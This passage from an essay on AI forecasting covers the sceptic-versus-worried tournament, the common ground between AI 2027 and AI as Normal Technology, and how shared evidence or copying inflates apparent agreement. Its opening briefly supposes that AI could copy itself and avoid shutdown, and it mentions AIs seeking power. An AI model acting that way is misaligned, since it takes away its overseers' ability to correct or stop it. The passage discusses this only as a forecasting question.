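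One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration. The worried group would be reassured if years of progress passed without one. Otherwise, the two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The worried group's best questions were about alignment, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AIs seeking power. Neither group expected to learn much about the risk from near-term economic effects or from progress in many of AI's abilities.

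The groups were much closer when they considered a wider range of harms over the next 1,000 years. The worried group put the chance of a severe outcome, such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the sceptics expect the danger to be spread over centuries, while the worried group expects it to be concentrated before 2100. This probably explains part of the narrower gap, but the longer-range question also covered more harms. Measuring how much timing matters would require forecasts of the same harms over both periods.

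The sceptics were also more inclined to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. One reader suggested that the worried group might favour such arguments because of what it predicts. People who expect the future to resemble the past can point to history, but people who predict a break with history need a theory of why it will happen.

### What two opposing camps signed

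In November 2025, two opposing groups described what they agree on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write *AI 2027*. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had predicted that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The Asterisk article grew out of a two-day workshop the previous July, where Larsen, Kapoor, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini and others looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

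The authors agreed on several forecasts:

- By 2027 or 2028, a single AI system could match or beat experts on all the ability benchmarks that AI companies were then reporting.
- At the end of 2029, AI might still fail at simple tasks, such as reliably booking a flight on an ordinary website.
- "Strong AGI", which can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as top humans, would probably not arrive before 2029.
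- Until then, AI would remain a normal technology that speeds up research without transforming it, because the parts it couldn't do would hold up the rest.
- AI would matter at least as much as the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed with *AI 2027* about what good benchmark scores mean and what happens later. They expected people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least 50 years. They thought an AI would need extensive real-world experience to become a strong AGI, which would limit the speed of progress. *AI 2027* argued that AI companies could build one by automating their own research. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls this the biggest disagreement between the two sides and predicts that AI will start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, explains why a middle ground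 is hard to find.

Some of the agreement depends on loose wording. The forecasters called it "possible" that AI would beat the benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and someone could honestly agree with that whether they thought it 20% or 80% likely. They also agreed that before strong AGI, research would speed up "but not dramatically so". Because they gave no number, METR's estimate a year later that development at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before could count for or against the shared forecast.

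The forecast about strong AGI was clearer, but it soon became less secure. When they signed the statement, Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Nine months later, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything was November 2028. That date assumes no deliberate slowdown, so he could still sign the statement if he thought a slowdown likely, but not if he expected none.

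Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself. So the two sides agree that at least one event is important. They were still working together on ways to tell early which of them was right.

### Shared evidence or copying

As with the AI Futures Model's three anchors, agreement between forecasters is weaker evidence if their errors are correlated. If n forecasters make errors of similar size and every pair of errors has a correlation ρ, their average is about as accurate as the average of

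n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. With 264 people and a correlation of 0.3, that is only 3.3. The correlation can be high because people have copied each other or because they have all used the same evidence. Either way, their number matters less than it seems to. But people who share only evidence should change their minds when it changes, while people who copy may wait for whoever they are following.

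Kokotajlo and Lifland do both. In his interview with Filan, Lifland said that he, Kokotajlo and Larsen had discussed and worked on every part of *AI 2027* to some extent. He and Kokotajlo also used the same median doubling time for the time horizon until April 2026, when they chose different values after looking at the same new data from METR. Their agreement looks more like the result of shared evidence than of copying, because their headline dates would probably not have stayed two years apart if one simply followed the other.

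On coding uplift, however, Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months instead of about 3.5, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Deferring may well have made his forecast more accurate, but it also means that averaging his forecast with Lifland's counts Lifland's opinion more than once. If Lifland's estimate were six months, for example, the two published estimates would average 5.5 months, while their separate judgements would average about 4.75.

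The AI Futures Project also gave a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who expected automated research even sooner. The group argued that if nobody at those companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then. This is reasonable if the researchers know things that outsiders don't, but to the extent that they formed their views by reading *AI 2027*, they would be repeating the group's own forecast.

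Survey respondents may agree because the organizers gave them the same information. Karger and colleagues displayed historical data prominently beside their questions and think this may have kept forecasts too close to past trends. Every group's median forecast for growth in 2030 was between 2.4% and 2.5%, close to the 2.4% average of the previous five years. The researchers could test this by hiding the data from half of the respondents.

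LEAP's panelists rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, halving the gap between the two groups. Both groups may have been reacting to the same progress in AI, or the superforecasters may have moved towards the experts. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25, so whatever moved the other two groups had little effect on people who follow AI less closely.

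In the 2023 project, Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. A person can reasonably learn from a well-informed colleague's change of mind. But if everyone in a group is waiting for the others, they may keep agreeing long after the evidence has changed, then all change their minds at once because a few did.
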